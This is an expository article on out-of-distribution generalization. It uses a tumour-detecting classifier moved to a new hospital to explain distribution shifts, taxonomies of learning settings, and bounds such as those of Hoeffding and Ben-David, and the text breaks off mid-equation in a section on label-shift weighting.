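# Settings for out-of-distribution generalization, classified by what data is available before and after deployment

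## In-distribution generalization and what deployment can change

Out-of-distribution generalization is the ability of a machine-learning model to perform well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Standard machine-learning theory covers the case where training data and new data come from the same probability distribution. In practice, the distribution often changes, for example when a hospital buys new scanners, someone moves wildlife cameras to another forest, or customers change their habits. Such a change is called a distribution shift. Researchers have divided the problem into settings with names such as domain adaptation, domain generalization, test-time training and continual learning, but the names overlap and researchers use them loosely. The settings differ mainly in which data developers can use before deployment and which data the model receives only afterwards.

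Take a classifier that finds tumours in images of stained tissue. Its developers have slides from hospitals A, B and C, on which pathologists have marked the tumours. Then hospital D starts to use it.

### Two stages, and where the test set belongs

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook from the University of Tübingen, divides the life of such a model into two stages, development and deployment. During development, people train the model and make all design choices, including the hyperparameters (values that training does not set, such as the learning rate). During deployment, the finished model is used on real inputs.

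A domain is a distribution from which data come, so each hospital in the example is a domain. A, B and C are source domains because they supply the training data, and D is the target domain, on which the model must perform. The task is what the model has to predict from the input, including the set of possible answers, which here are tumour and no tumour. Moving to hospital D changes the domain but not the task. People choose the task, and the same slides could also be used to predict a patient's age. A setting specifies which data and other resources the developers have, and what the model will face in deployment. Mucsányi and colleagues count even the engineers' experience among these resources.

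The test set is hard to classify as part of development or deployment. Academics assign it to deployment because it stands in for the real world, and they score the model on these labelled slides from D only after finishing it. On a strict view, the scoring is still part of development, because someone had to obtain labels from D, and once the score influences any decision, the developers have received information about D. Mucsányi and colleagues describe three loops that run at different speeds. Training adjusts the model's parameters within milliseconds or seconds. Developers use a validation set, kept apart from the training data, to choose hyperparameters over minutes or days. Over months or years, researchers across the field abandon the methods that score badly on the test set.

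Papers nearly always follow the academic convention, which works as long as nobody tunes anything to the test score. A hospital that buys the classifier should take the strict view, because its patients were not in any test set.

### The case in which nothing changes

In the first case, the classifier is used only at hospitals A, B and C, and new slides arrive from them in the same proportions as before. This is in-distribution generalization because the deployment examples, though new, come from the same distribution as the training data.

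Here the developers can find out in advance how accurate the model will be. They set some labelled examples aside, train on the rest, and count the correct answers on the examples they held out. Each of these contributes a 1 if the model is right and a 0 if it is wrong. If the examples are independent draws from the deployment distribution, the ones and zeros behave like flips of a biased coin, and the coin's bias is exactly the accuracy $a$ that the model will have in deployment. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the measured average $\hat{a}$ of $n$ such draws can stray from $a$:

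$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat{a}-a| \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2).$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 held-out examples this gives $\sqrt{3.689/20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, or about ±1.4 percentage points. A model that gets 93% of them right will, with 95% confidence, be between 91.6% and 94.4% accurate in deployment. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or design. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for every possible accuracy. For a model near 93%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of roughly half a point. Halving either margin takes four times as many examples.

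*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states the guarantee's conditions with its version of the bound. The held-out examples must be independent draws from the distribution of interest, and independent of the training set. The proof fixes the classifier before drawing the examples. Developers who try many models and keep the one with the best test score are instead choosing the classifier after seeing how it does on the examples. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the best score will then overstate the model's performance, sometimes substantially.

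Independence is harder to achieve than it looks, and tissue slides are an example. The hospital example has a real counterpart in Camelyon17-WILDS, one of the benchmarks in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020). It contains about 450,000 small square patches cut from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to predict whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data and correspond to A, B and C. A fourth is used for model selection, which means choosing among trained models and hyperparameters. The fifth is the test hospital, D.

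The benchmark also has 33,560 held-out patches from the three training hospitals, enough to estimate accuracy to within a point by the formula above, but they come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Patches from one slide share a patient and a stain, and neighbouring patches in this dataset overlap at the edges. Thirty new slides would be a cleaner check, with the average accuracy on each slide as one observation, but with $n = 30$ the margin is ±25 points. Koh and colleagues provide no in-distribution test set for this dataset, arguing that in practice nobody has labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches.

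### What happens at hospital D

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss on the pooled training data. Over ten training runs, Koh and colleagues averaged 93.2% accuracy on the held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. Half the patches contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%.

Hoeffding's inequality has not failed here. It still describes A, B and C correctly. What fails at D is the assumption that the held-out examples come from the deployment distribution, and more slides from A, B and C would only narrow the interval around a number that D has no use for. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the situation as

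$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where $R$ is the expected loss of the model $f$, $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ the deployment distribution. The equation is true by definition, since $\Delta$ is simply the difference between the two losses. Its use is to separate a term that held-out data can measure from a term about which they contain no information.

The shift could have caused the 23-point drop, or the tissue at D might just be harder to judge, in which case a model trained there would struggle too. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of D's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The standard errors are about 2 and 3 points, so the gain is much larger than the noise, and difficulty cannot explain it because the test patches were the same both times. The remaining ten points are still unexplained.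 One slide is very little data, and the researchers think a model could reach higher accuracy with more.

They also picked the fifth hospital for the test because its patches looked the most unusual. Its 70% is therefore closer to a bad case than to a typical one, and the 85% at the fourth hospital shows how much the result depends on which hospital D is.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

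Let $x$ be a patch and $y$ its label. A domain is a joint distribution $p(x,y)$, and the rules of probability allow two ways of writing it as a product:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes and which one stays fixed.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | At hospital D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, the mix of images | $p(y\mid x)$, the label that a given image gets | The laboratory uses a different stain, and pathologists judge the tissue as before |
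| Label shift | $p(y)$, how common each label is | $p(x\mid y)$, what tumour and normal tissue look like | D screens healthy people, and few of its patches contain tumour |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | nothing in particular | D's pathologists ignore very small clusters of tumour cells that A, B and C mark as tumour |

Covariate shift is the natural first description of the benchmark. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found that staining was the main source of variation between these hospitals.

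Label shift can make a model's probabilities wrong even when every image looks familiar. Suppose half the training patches contained tumour, and the model correctly gives some patch a 70% probability of tumour. Tumour tissue is then 7/3 times as likely as normal tissue to look like that patch. If only 5% of patches at D contain tumour, the odds become 7/3 × 5/95, or about 0.12, and the correct probability is 11%. The benchmark doesn't reveal this problem because its two classes are balanced in every part of the data, whereas the classes in real slides are usually very uneven.

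Label shift also changes $p(y\mid x)$, from 70% to 11% for this patch, so the definitions have to say what stays fixed as well as what changes. The fixed part also determines the remedy. Under label shift, knowing the share of tumour patches at D is enough to correct the model's probabilities. Under pure concept shift, the images at D may be distributed exactly as before, so no number of unlabelled images would reveal the problem. Somebody has to supply labels from D or explain D's rule.

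Zhao considers the most common mistake to be naming a shift without asking whether the supposedly stable part is likely to be stable. For example, calling a change in staining covariate shift assumes that $p(y\mid x)$ is the same at D. If no patch from A, B or C had D's colours, the training data contain no evidence for or against this, so the assumption rests on what people know about stains. A real hospital may well have a new stain, different patients and its own labelling rule all at once.

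Papers also differ in how they use these terms. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept shift" mainly for the appearance of classes that were absent from the training data, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. If a task includes its set of possible answers, a new class that the model must name creates a new task, but D's stricter rule about small clusters does not. Mucsányi and colleagues offer one definition of a task as $p(y\mid x)$ itself, which would make every concept shift a change of task. It is therefore useful to check the formula in any paper that uses these terms.

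### What the training data leave open

Even a very good learning method can't work out from A, B and C alone what to do at D, as a toy example from Mucsányi and colleagues shows. Each image contains one coloured shape. In the training set, every circle is red and labelled 0, every triangle is green and labelled 1, and every square is blue and labelled 2. One model might learn to classify by shape and another by colour. Both get every training and held-out image right, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee for both.

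Now suppose all nine combinations of shape and colour appear equally often in deployment. If the developers meant shape, the shape model scores 100% and the colour model scores 33%, the same as guessing. If they meant colour, the scores are reversed. Whatever the training method, a model scores at most 67% on at least one of the two tasks. The tasks agree on the three combinations from training and disagree on the other six, so a model's answer for a new combination, such as a red square, can be correct for only one task. The six new combinations therefore give at most six correct answers across both tasks, so at least one task gets three or fewer. Adding the three combinations from training gives at most six correct out of nine on that task.

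Zhao proves the general version in the same way. The proof uses two labelling rules that agree everywhere except in a region of inputs that occurs in deployment but never in training, where they give opposite labels. The training data are identical under both rules, so any method that learns from those data alone produces the same model for both, and that model is wrong somewhere in that region under at least one rule.

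In practice, a network's behaviour is less arbitrary than this may suggest. In a study that Mucsányi and colleagues describe, networks favoured colour over size, size over shape, and shape over orientation, regardless of architecture. Favouring colour is a problem for stained tissue, because stain colour can differ between hospitals. If all the tumour patches came from hospital A, with a purplish stain, and all the normal patches came from B and C, with a pinker one, a model could score perfectly by using stain colour alone. It would then label every patch from a hospital with purplish slides as tumour.

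Each hospital contributes equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, so models cannot use that crude shortcut. Accuracy still falls at D. It also varies between the ten runs, which differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues concluded that some models do well both in and out of distribution, but that the training and validation data do not reliably identify them.

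Arjovsky (2019) states in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that the problem is unsolvable without assumptions about the task at hand. In the toy example, a few labelled red squares would settle whether the label depends on shape or colour. Unlabelled red squares would not be enough, because they show that shape and colour can vary separately but not which one to follow. Domain labels, which record the domain each example came from, add nothing if the domains are the colours, because they repeat what the labels already contain.

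Data from several domains can help when a spurious correlation is imperfect and differs between domains. Arjovsky imagines photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one and 90% in the other. The difference suggests that the background is unreliable. With enough data from either country, ordinary training should learn to rely on the animal's shape, because only the shape predicts the label perfectly. When data are limited and the network is large, ordinary training can still rely on the pasture.

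Knowledge can take the place of data. A developer who knows that stain colour is irrelevant to the diagnosis can recolour the training patches at random, and Koh and colleagues cite work in which this closed the gap on a variant of the same dataset. But this knowledge is an extra resource, just as a labelled slide from D would be. A team can't use a method that depends on a resource it lacks, so it makes sense to sort settings by the data and other resources they allow. Koh and colleagues do this on a small scale by running two leaderboards for their hospital benchmark. One bars colour-specific techniques and models already trained on other datasets, so that entrants compete only with others who had the same resources.

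## How to identify a setting from its data

A reader can identify a setting by asking what data the developers had before deployment and what data the model receives after it. Five questions are enough to separate the settings that Mucsányi and colleagues define. The first question is about the task, because most methods for a new domain assume that the set of possible answers has stayed the same.

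1. Is the deployment task present in development? It is if hospital D wants the same two answers, tumour or no tumour. If D wants the model to name the type of tumour instead, the developers may have a few labelled examples of each type, or none. To find out, compare the sets of labels.
2. Do the developers have any data from the target domain, and do those data have labels? A single slide from D counts.
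3. How many source domains are there, and do the developers know which example came from which? Someone may have pooled the slides from A, B and C without recording the hospital. Methods that compare hospitals then can't run unless an algorithm guesses the grouping, and Mucsányi and colleagues warn that such guesses are never perfect and rest on extra assumptions. Domain labels can also enter a method unannounced. A team that fills each training batch from a single hospital is using them, whatever its paper calls the procedure.
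4. Do deployment inputs change the model, and do labels come with them? A change need not involve retraining. Many networks rescale their internal signals with averages from the training data, and recomputing those averages from D's slides alters the model's answers.
5. Do new domains or tasks keep arriving, and must the model stay good at the old ones? If D has its own copy of the model, D loses nothing when that copy gets worse on slides from A. A supplier that runs one model for every hospital has to prevent this loss, which researchers call forgetting.

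The table gives the answers for the nine settings in the textbook.

| Setting | Data in development | What the model meets in deployment | Does the model change in deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (ID) generalization | Labelled data from one domain | The same domain and task | No |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data, plus some target data with or without labels | The target domain, same task | No |
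| Domain generalization | Labelled data from several source domains, with domain labels | A new domain, same task | No |
| Test-time training | Labelled source data | A new domain, same task | Yes, using inputs with or without labels |
| Domain-incremental continual learning | Labelled data from one domain | One new domain after another, same task | Yes, using a few labels from each domain, and old performance should last |
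| Zero-shot learning | Data for other tasks | A new task | No |
| K-shot learning | Data for another task, plus K labelled examples per class for the deployment task | The deployment task | No |
| Meta-learning with K-shot learning | Data for several other tasks, plus K labelled examples per class for the deployment task | The deployment task | No |
| Task-incremental continual learning | Data for a first task | One new task after another | Yes, using a few labels from each task, and old performance should last |

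In K-shot learning, K is a small number such as 5. Meta-learning means training on several tasks to get better at learning new ones. The common practice of training a model on a large image collection and then fitting it to a small labelled dataset is K-shot learning in this scheme. Mucsányi and colleagues say that definitions vary from paper to paper and that they set the boundaries only for their book.

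### The hospital example, one change at a time

If a model is trained on labelled slides from hospitals A, B and C, with a record of which hospital each slide came from, and is then used at hospital D with no data from D beforehand and no updates after release, the setting is domain generalization. If only A, B and C use the model, the setting is ID generalization.

If D sends 200 unlabelled slides before the release, the problem becomes domain adaptation, because the developers can compare D's stain with the others and adjust the model to it. It is still domain adaptation in the textbook's scheme if the slides are labelled. Koh and colleagues therefore changed the setting when they moved one of D's ten slides into the training set. Ranking a method trained with that slide against one trained without it would be unfair.

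If D delivers its 200 slides only after the release, and the model updates itself on them as they arrive, the setting is test-time training. Even if the slides are the same ones developers could have received before the release, the later timing means they can no longer inspect the adjusted model before anyone relies on it.

Hospitals E and F join later. Each labels a few slides, the supplier uses them to update the shared model, and hospital A still expects the accuracy it had at the start. This is domain-incremental continual learning, although the textbook's version starts from a single domain, so A, B and C would have to count as one domain.

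The remaining settings involve a new task. Suppose D wants the model to distinguish four types of tumour that nobody labelled at A, B or C. Without labelled examples, this is zero-shot learning, and the model needs some other information about the types, such as a written description. With five labelled patches of each type, it is 5-shot learning. If the developers also trained the model beforehand on several other tasks, such as spotting dividing cells and telling fat from muscle, so that it would learn new ones quickly, it is meta-learning with 5-shot learning. If D adds a task every year and wants the model to still perform the old ones, it is task-incremental continual learning.

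### What kind of difference the model faces

Mucsányi and colleagues also classify settings by how deployment differs from development, independently of what data is available. They use the idea of a cue, a property that varies between examples, such as colour, shape or size. Their running example is a system that recognizes people in an office.

| Kind of difference | In deployment | In the office | At hospital D |
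|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain | Cues that never occurred in development | Someone arrives in a party costume for the first time | The laboratory uses a stain that A, B and C never used |
| Cross-bias | New combinations of familiar cues | Someone wears a colleague's jacket | Normal tissue is purplish, a colour that only tumours had in development |
| Adversarial | Worst-case inputs, chosen by a real or imagined opponent | Someone wears a mask of another person's face | Someone alters an image slightly so that the model misses the tumour |

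They say the list is incomplete. The two axes are independent, so a reader who knows only that a paper is about domain adaptation doesn't know which of these differences apply to its model.

The combination can determine whether a problem is solvable. If stain and diagnosis coincide perfectly on the slides, a model cannot learn from them which of the two to follow, as with the coloured shapes. Mucsányi and colleagues describe two ways to make the problem solvable. One is to add a small share of examples that break the correlation, together with labels for the stain. These examples don't have to come from D. Papers write the share as $\rho$ and vary it. The problem gets harder as $\rho$ shrinks and is unsolvable again at $\rho = 0$, so a description of the setting should include the value of $\rho$. The other way is to obtain labelled data from D, which amounts to domain adaptation before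 the release and test-time training after it. According to the textbook, conference papers often claim to solve the perfectly correlated version with no extra information. Readers of such a paper should check whether its method relies on extra information that the paper doesn't mention.

The axes are not quite as independent as the textbook suggests. It defines a cross-domain difference by cues that were absent during development. Developers who have unlabelled slides from D have already seen D's stain, so under a strict reading of this definition, domain adaptation could never involve a cross-domain difference. The definition works better if the cues only have to be absent from the labelled source data.

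Some surveys classify by both the kind of shift and the available data. *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) sorts related problems in one table by covariate shift, concept shift and access to the target domain. Tamang and colleagues first divide methods by the kind of shift, then compare the covariate-shift methods by the data they can use.

### Two rival tables

Two tables from 2020 describe settings more formally. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a software suite for comparing domain generalization methods. They write $L^d$ for labelled data from domain $d$ and $U^d$ for unlabelled data from it, and they list the training inputs and the test inputs of each setting. With the hospitals numbered 1 to 4 and D as number 4, two of their rows become

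$$\text{domain generalization:}\quad L^1, L^2, L^3 \;\to\; U^4$$

$$\text{domain adaptation:}\quad L^1, L^2, L^3, U^4 \;\to\; U^4$$

with training inputs to the left of the arrow and test inputs to the right. The two settings differ by a single symbol. The notation has no symbol for the task, however, so it cannot distinguish a new task from a new domain.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that adjusts a trained model while it is in use, and includes a table showing how its setting differs from similar ones. The version below replaces the symbols with words. A loss is the quantity that learning reduces.

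| Setting | Source data | Target data | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None | Inputs and labels | Supervised loss on the target data | None |
| Domain adaptation | Inputs and labels | Inputs only | Supervised loss on the source data, plus a loss that links source and target inputs | None |
| Test-time training | Inputs and labels | Inputs only | Supervised loss on the source data, plus a label-free loss on the source inputs | The same label-free loss, now on the target inputs |
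| Fully test-time adaptation | None | Inputs only | None | A label-free loss on the target inputs |

The loss columns show when the data is used. Domain adaptation and test-time training have the same entries for source and target data, but domain adaptation uses the target inputs in the training loss, while test-time training uses them in the test loss.

The table also separates test-time training from fully test-time adaptation, which share one row in the textbook. In test-time training, the developers also train the model in advance on a second task that needs no labels, such as predicting the angle of a rotated image. This task supplies the label-free loss in the table. Fully test-time adaptation doesn't need this preparation, so Hospital D could apply it to a classifier that it bought, without slides from A, B and C or the developers' help. "None" under source data means that whoever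 adapts the model has no source data, although the developers trained it on some.

### Where the three tables disagree

| | Mucsányi and colleagues | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled target data before deployment | Domain adaptation | Transfer learning | Fine-tuning |
| Domain labels in domain generalization | Part of the setting | Implied, with one dataset per domain | No entry |
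| Labels during test-time training | Allowed | No entry | Excluded |
| Continual learning | In deployment | In training | No entry |

All three sources use "domain adaptation" when developers have labelled source data and unlabelled target data. When the target data is labelled, they use different names and assume different source data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz combine labelled target data with unlabelled source data in their row for transfer learning, while Wang and colleagues include no source data in fine-tuning. Koh and colleagues tried combining labelled slides from A, B and C with one labelled slide from D, which is domain adaptation in the textbook but matches no row exactly in the other two tables. Surveys also disagree. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) accepts labelled or unlabelled target data in domain adaptation, while Tamang and colleagues reserve the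 term for unlabelled data and call the labelled case transfer learning. When a paper on tissue slides reports a result for domain adaptation, readers may therefore need to check whether pathologists at the target hospital supplied labels.

The textbook says explicitly that domain generalization includes domain labels, and that few papers mention this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz never list them, but their separate datasets $L^1, L^2, L^3$ provide the same information. They also run ordinary training (ERM) as a domain generalization method, even though it doesn't use domain labels. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization*, include a version with only one source domain, where domain labels would have nothing to distinguish. Distinguishing the data a setting provides from the data a method uses resolves the confusion. A hospital network that never recorded domain labels can't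 use a method that depends on them, but a method that ignores them can still be competitive where they are available.

Zhou and colleagues also count some problems with new sets of labels as domain generalization, such as matching photographs of the same person across cameras when the people in the test set are not in the training set. This would be a new task by the first of the five questions, so a reader using the textbook's table would look for methods in the wrong row.

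Mucsányi and colleagues do not specify whether anyone labels the inputs during test-time training. Wang and colleagues rule out labels because a model has to make predictions on new data before anyone can collect and annotate them. This reasoning is convincing for the first slides from D, but less so for the following months, when D's pathologists will have confirmed or corrected many of the model's answers.

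The last disagreement is about when continual learning happens. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list an endless series of labelled datasets, $L^1, \ldots, L^\infty$, as training inputs. The textbook places only the first domain before deployment and the others during it. Both may be describing the same events, since the slides from hospital E are training data when they arrive, and the model is already in use by then. Readers need to find out whether the researchers measured accuracy at E before or after the model learned from E's labels. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021) separates continual learning from domain generalization because in continual learning the learner has access to the target domain at each time step.

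### What later taxonomies change

Later authors have mostly subdivided the settings in which a model changes after its release. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) distinguishes test-time adaptation, in which a trained model adapts online while it makes predictions, from source-free domain adaptation, in which a trained model adapts offline. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, instead treat source-free domain adaptation as the offline form of test-time adaptation. Suppose D scans slides for a month, lets the model adapt to all of them in several passes, and only then asks for diagnoses. Both surveys would call this source-free domain adaptation, but only the second would also count it as test-time adaptation.

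Niu and colleagues describe each method by the feedback it uses, the part of the system it updates, the time over which it learns, and its purpose. Like the textbook, and unlike Wang and colleagues, they allow the feedback to include labels. It can consist of human judgements that an answer is right or wrong, labels that the system requests for selected inputs, or preferences between two outputs. They also treat access to source data as a scale instead of a yes-or-no choice. The hospital may keep the labelled source data, something less, such as summary statistics, or only the model. They exclude feedback that is stored for later retraining. If D's pathologists correct the model's mistakes and the supplier uses the corrections for next year's version, the corrections are development data for that version, because the current model has learned nothing from them.

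Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, describe a setting that is missing from the textbook's table, in which one new domain follows another and no labels ever arrive. They contrast it with standard continual learning on several points that the older tables leave out:

- A continual learner may usually store and reuse old examples, go through each dataset many times, and know when a new domain begins.
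- In continual test-time adaptation, the model gets each batch once, nobody announces a change of domain, and the original training data are unavailable.

In continual learning, forgetting means that accuracy on earlier tasks falls, whereas in continual test-time adaptation, the main concern is that the model loses the general ability it had at deployment.

The biggest change of approach comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting in an environment and collecting rewards. The agent generates much of its own data, so a list of datasets describes its situation badly. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from a single step of interaction. The environment is in a state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment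 moves to a new state $s'$ and returns a reward $r$. The joint probability of these five things is a product of five factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

Each factor corresponds to something that can change: the state in which an episode starts, how the agent observes the state, how a computer carries out the agent's decisions (for example, with coarser rounding), how the environment responds, and the rule for rewards. The change can happen between training and evaluation, during ongoing learning, or both. Wibowo and colleagues specify a shift by naming the changed component and the timing. They treat differences in the data an agent collects as consequences of a shift. Such differences can also arise without a shift, because the agent has learned to behave differently.

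One example shows why observations alone are not enough to identify a shift. An agent starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Then the probability falls to 0.3 and somebody mirrors the camera image. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, although two components have changed.

It matters which component changes, because methods that cope with one change often fail under another. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed a published benchmark and estimated that PIE-G, a method designed to withstand visual changes, lost about 30% of its training performance under severe colour changes and 81% under severe changes of camera view. In their own experiments, three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) learned to reach a goal on a grid. When the obstacles began to move, DQN adapted best and PPO worst. When the agent's view shifted by one cell, the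 order reversed. Each condition had only five runs and the results varied a lot, so the ranking is uncertain. They also classified the shifts in eleven published studies and found none that changed the observation mechanism or the execution of decisions. The studies were chosen only as illustrations, but calling one of their methods robust to distribution shift without naming the component would go beyond the evidence.

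This taxonomy is closest to the textbook's axis for the kind of difference, but it also includes timing. It has no separate category for data that developers collected in advance from the new environment, so it can only supplement the five questions.

### Why the list of data should come before the name

There are many more combinations of ingredients than names. Suppose the task is unchanged and there are several source domains. During development, target data can be absent, unlabelled or labelled (three options), and the developers may or may not know the domain labels (two options). After deployment, the model can stay fixed, or it can update with or without labels, and either kind of update may or may not have to preserve its old performance (five options). That makes $3 \times 2 \times 5 = 30$ combinations, and the textbook has four names for them. Some of the unnamed combinations are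 sensible projects. For example, D could send unlabelled slides before the release and let the model keep adapting afterwards, which is both domain adaptation and test-time training.

Some methods also don't fit the definition of the setting they are grouped under. Maharana and colleagues define continual test-time adaptation as having no access to source data, but note that some of its methods use a small amount. A hospital that has only the model could choose one of these methods based on the setting's name and then be unable to run it.

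A method is usable if the problem supplies everything on the method's list. Mucsányi and colleagues hold that comparing methods with different resources is unfair, but the unfairness only favors the method with more data. If that method wins, the extra data alone may explain it, while a win by the other method is more impressive because of its disadvantage. Wang and colleagues make this easy to judge, because their results tables mark whether each method used source data and target data, and whether it did so in training or in testing.

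Neither of the 2020 tables has a column for the data used to select a model. The hospital benchmark reserves a fourth hospital for this purpose. Most researchers would call the problem domain generalization, and they would still call it that if developers had to choose between models using held-out patches from A, B and C instead. But the fourth hospital lets developers test every candidate on slides from a laboratory that was not in its training data. Without that hospital, they could run such a test only by training again with A, B or C left out.

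## Domain adaptation, with target data available before deployment

If hospital D sends the developers a batch of slides months before it starts using the classifier, the setting is domain adaptation. The slides usually have no labels, because a hospital collects slides in its daily work but a pathologist has to spend time labeling each one. Most research therefore deals with unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the source data have labels and the target data don't.

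From unlabelled slides, the developers can learn about $p(x)$ at D, meaning the colours, the sharpness and the mix of tissue. To check whether D differs from A, B and C, they can train a second classifier to tell D's patches from the others. If it does no better than guessing on new patches, that type of classifier can't distinguish D from the other hospitals. But the developers can't detect a concept shift from unlabelled slides, so every method that improves a model with unlabelled data relies on some assumption about how images and labels are related.

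We can test that assumption with a few labels from D. By Hoeffding's inequality, 200 independent labelled patches measure accuracy to within about 10 points, enough to notice a fall from 93% to 70%. Labels also help in training, as Koh and colleagues found with their single slide from D.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the result behind much of this research. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers that a learning method can choose from, and let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the source and the target. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

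$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 \hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error at A, B and C, which held-out labelled slides can estimate.
- $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the divergence between the domains. Take two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ and compare how often they disagree on source patches with how often they disagree on D's. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs. Measuring a disagreement takes images but no labels.
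- The square root allows for chance in a sample of $m'$ unlabelled examples from each domain. The number $d$, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ are.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest value of $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)$ that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. The error of $h$ at D is at most the error of $h^*$ at D plus the share of D's patches on which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. That share is at most their disagreement rate on source patches plus half the divergence, and their disagreement rate on source patches is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound without the square-root term, which is needed because the developers have only a sample.

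Estimating $\lambda$ requires target labels, because $\lambda$ includes an error rate at D. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to measure it accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they assumed $\lambda$ was negligible because words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchen goods. The equivalent assumption for tissue is that one classifier could work well at all four hospitals.

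The bound is too loose to predict accuracy at ordinary sample sizes. The reviews had 1,600 word features, so a linear classifier has a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, the square-root term alone is about 9.7, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound is more useful for ranking sources. The distance between two types of product can be approximated by training a linear classifier to tell their reviews apart. If its error rate is $e$, the approximate distance is $2(1-2e)$, which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Classifiers trained on reviews of products more distant from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews.

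They also worked out how to use a few target labels in training. Their learner minimizes $\alpha\hat\varepsilon_T + (1-\alpha)\hat\varepsilon_S$, a weighted mix of the errors on the labelled target and source examples. The best $\alpha$ rises with the number of target labels and with the distance between the domains. For values close to those of the review data, the bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source entirely, once there are about 3,130 labelled target examples. More source data can't remove the bias caused by the difference between the domains.

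### Importance weighting

Since covariate shift leaves $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged, the developers can make the source data resemble D by giving each source example the weight $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. For any loss $\ell$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\ell] = \int p_S(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\,dx = \mathbb{E}_T[\ell].$$

Suppose 90% of source patches are pink and 10% purple, while at D 20% are pink and 80% purple. Pink patches get a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and purple ones get 0.8/0.1, or 8. If the model errs on 4% of pink patches and 20% of purple ones, its unweighted source error is 5.6% and its weighted source error is 16.8%, which equals its error at D.

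Developers can use the classifier that separates D's patches from the others to estimate the ratio of the two densities without knowing either one. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of patches from each side and gives a patch an 80% probability of coming from D, the patch's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

Weighting adds noise. With the weights above, 1,000 source patches contain about as much information as 155 equally weighted ones, because a hundred purple patches carry most of the total weight. If the source has no purple patches, there are none to weight more heavily. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) therefore replaces the divergence in the bound with a measure of how far the domains fail to overlap. Hospitals whose slides are easy to tell apart overlap little, so weighting suits a new mix of familiar images better than a new stain.

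Label shift calls for weights on classes instead of images. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, build on an earlier technique that estimates them without target labels. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal ones on held-out source data, and it flags 18% of all patches at D. If tumour and normal tissue look the same at D, the share $q$ of tumour patches there satisfies

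$$0.9q + 0.1(1-q) = 0.18,$$

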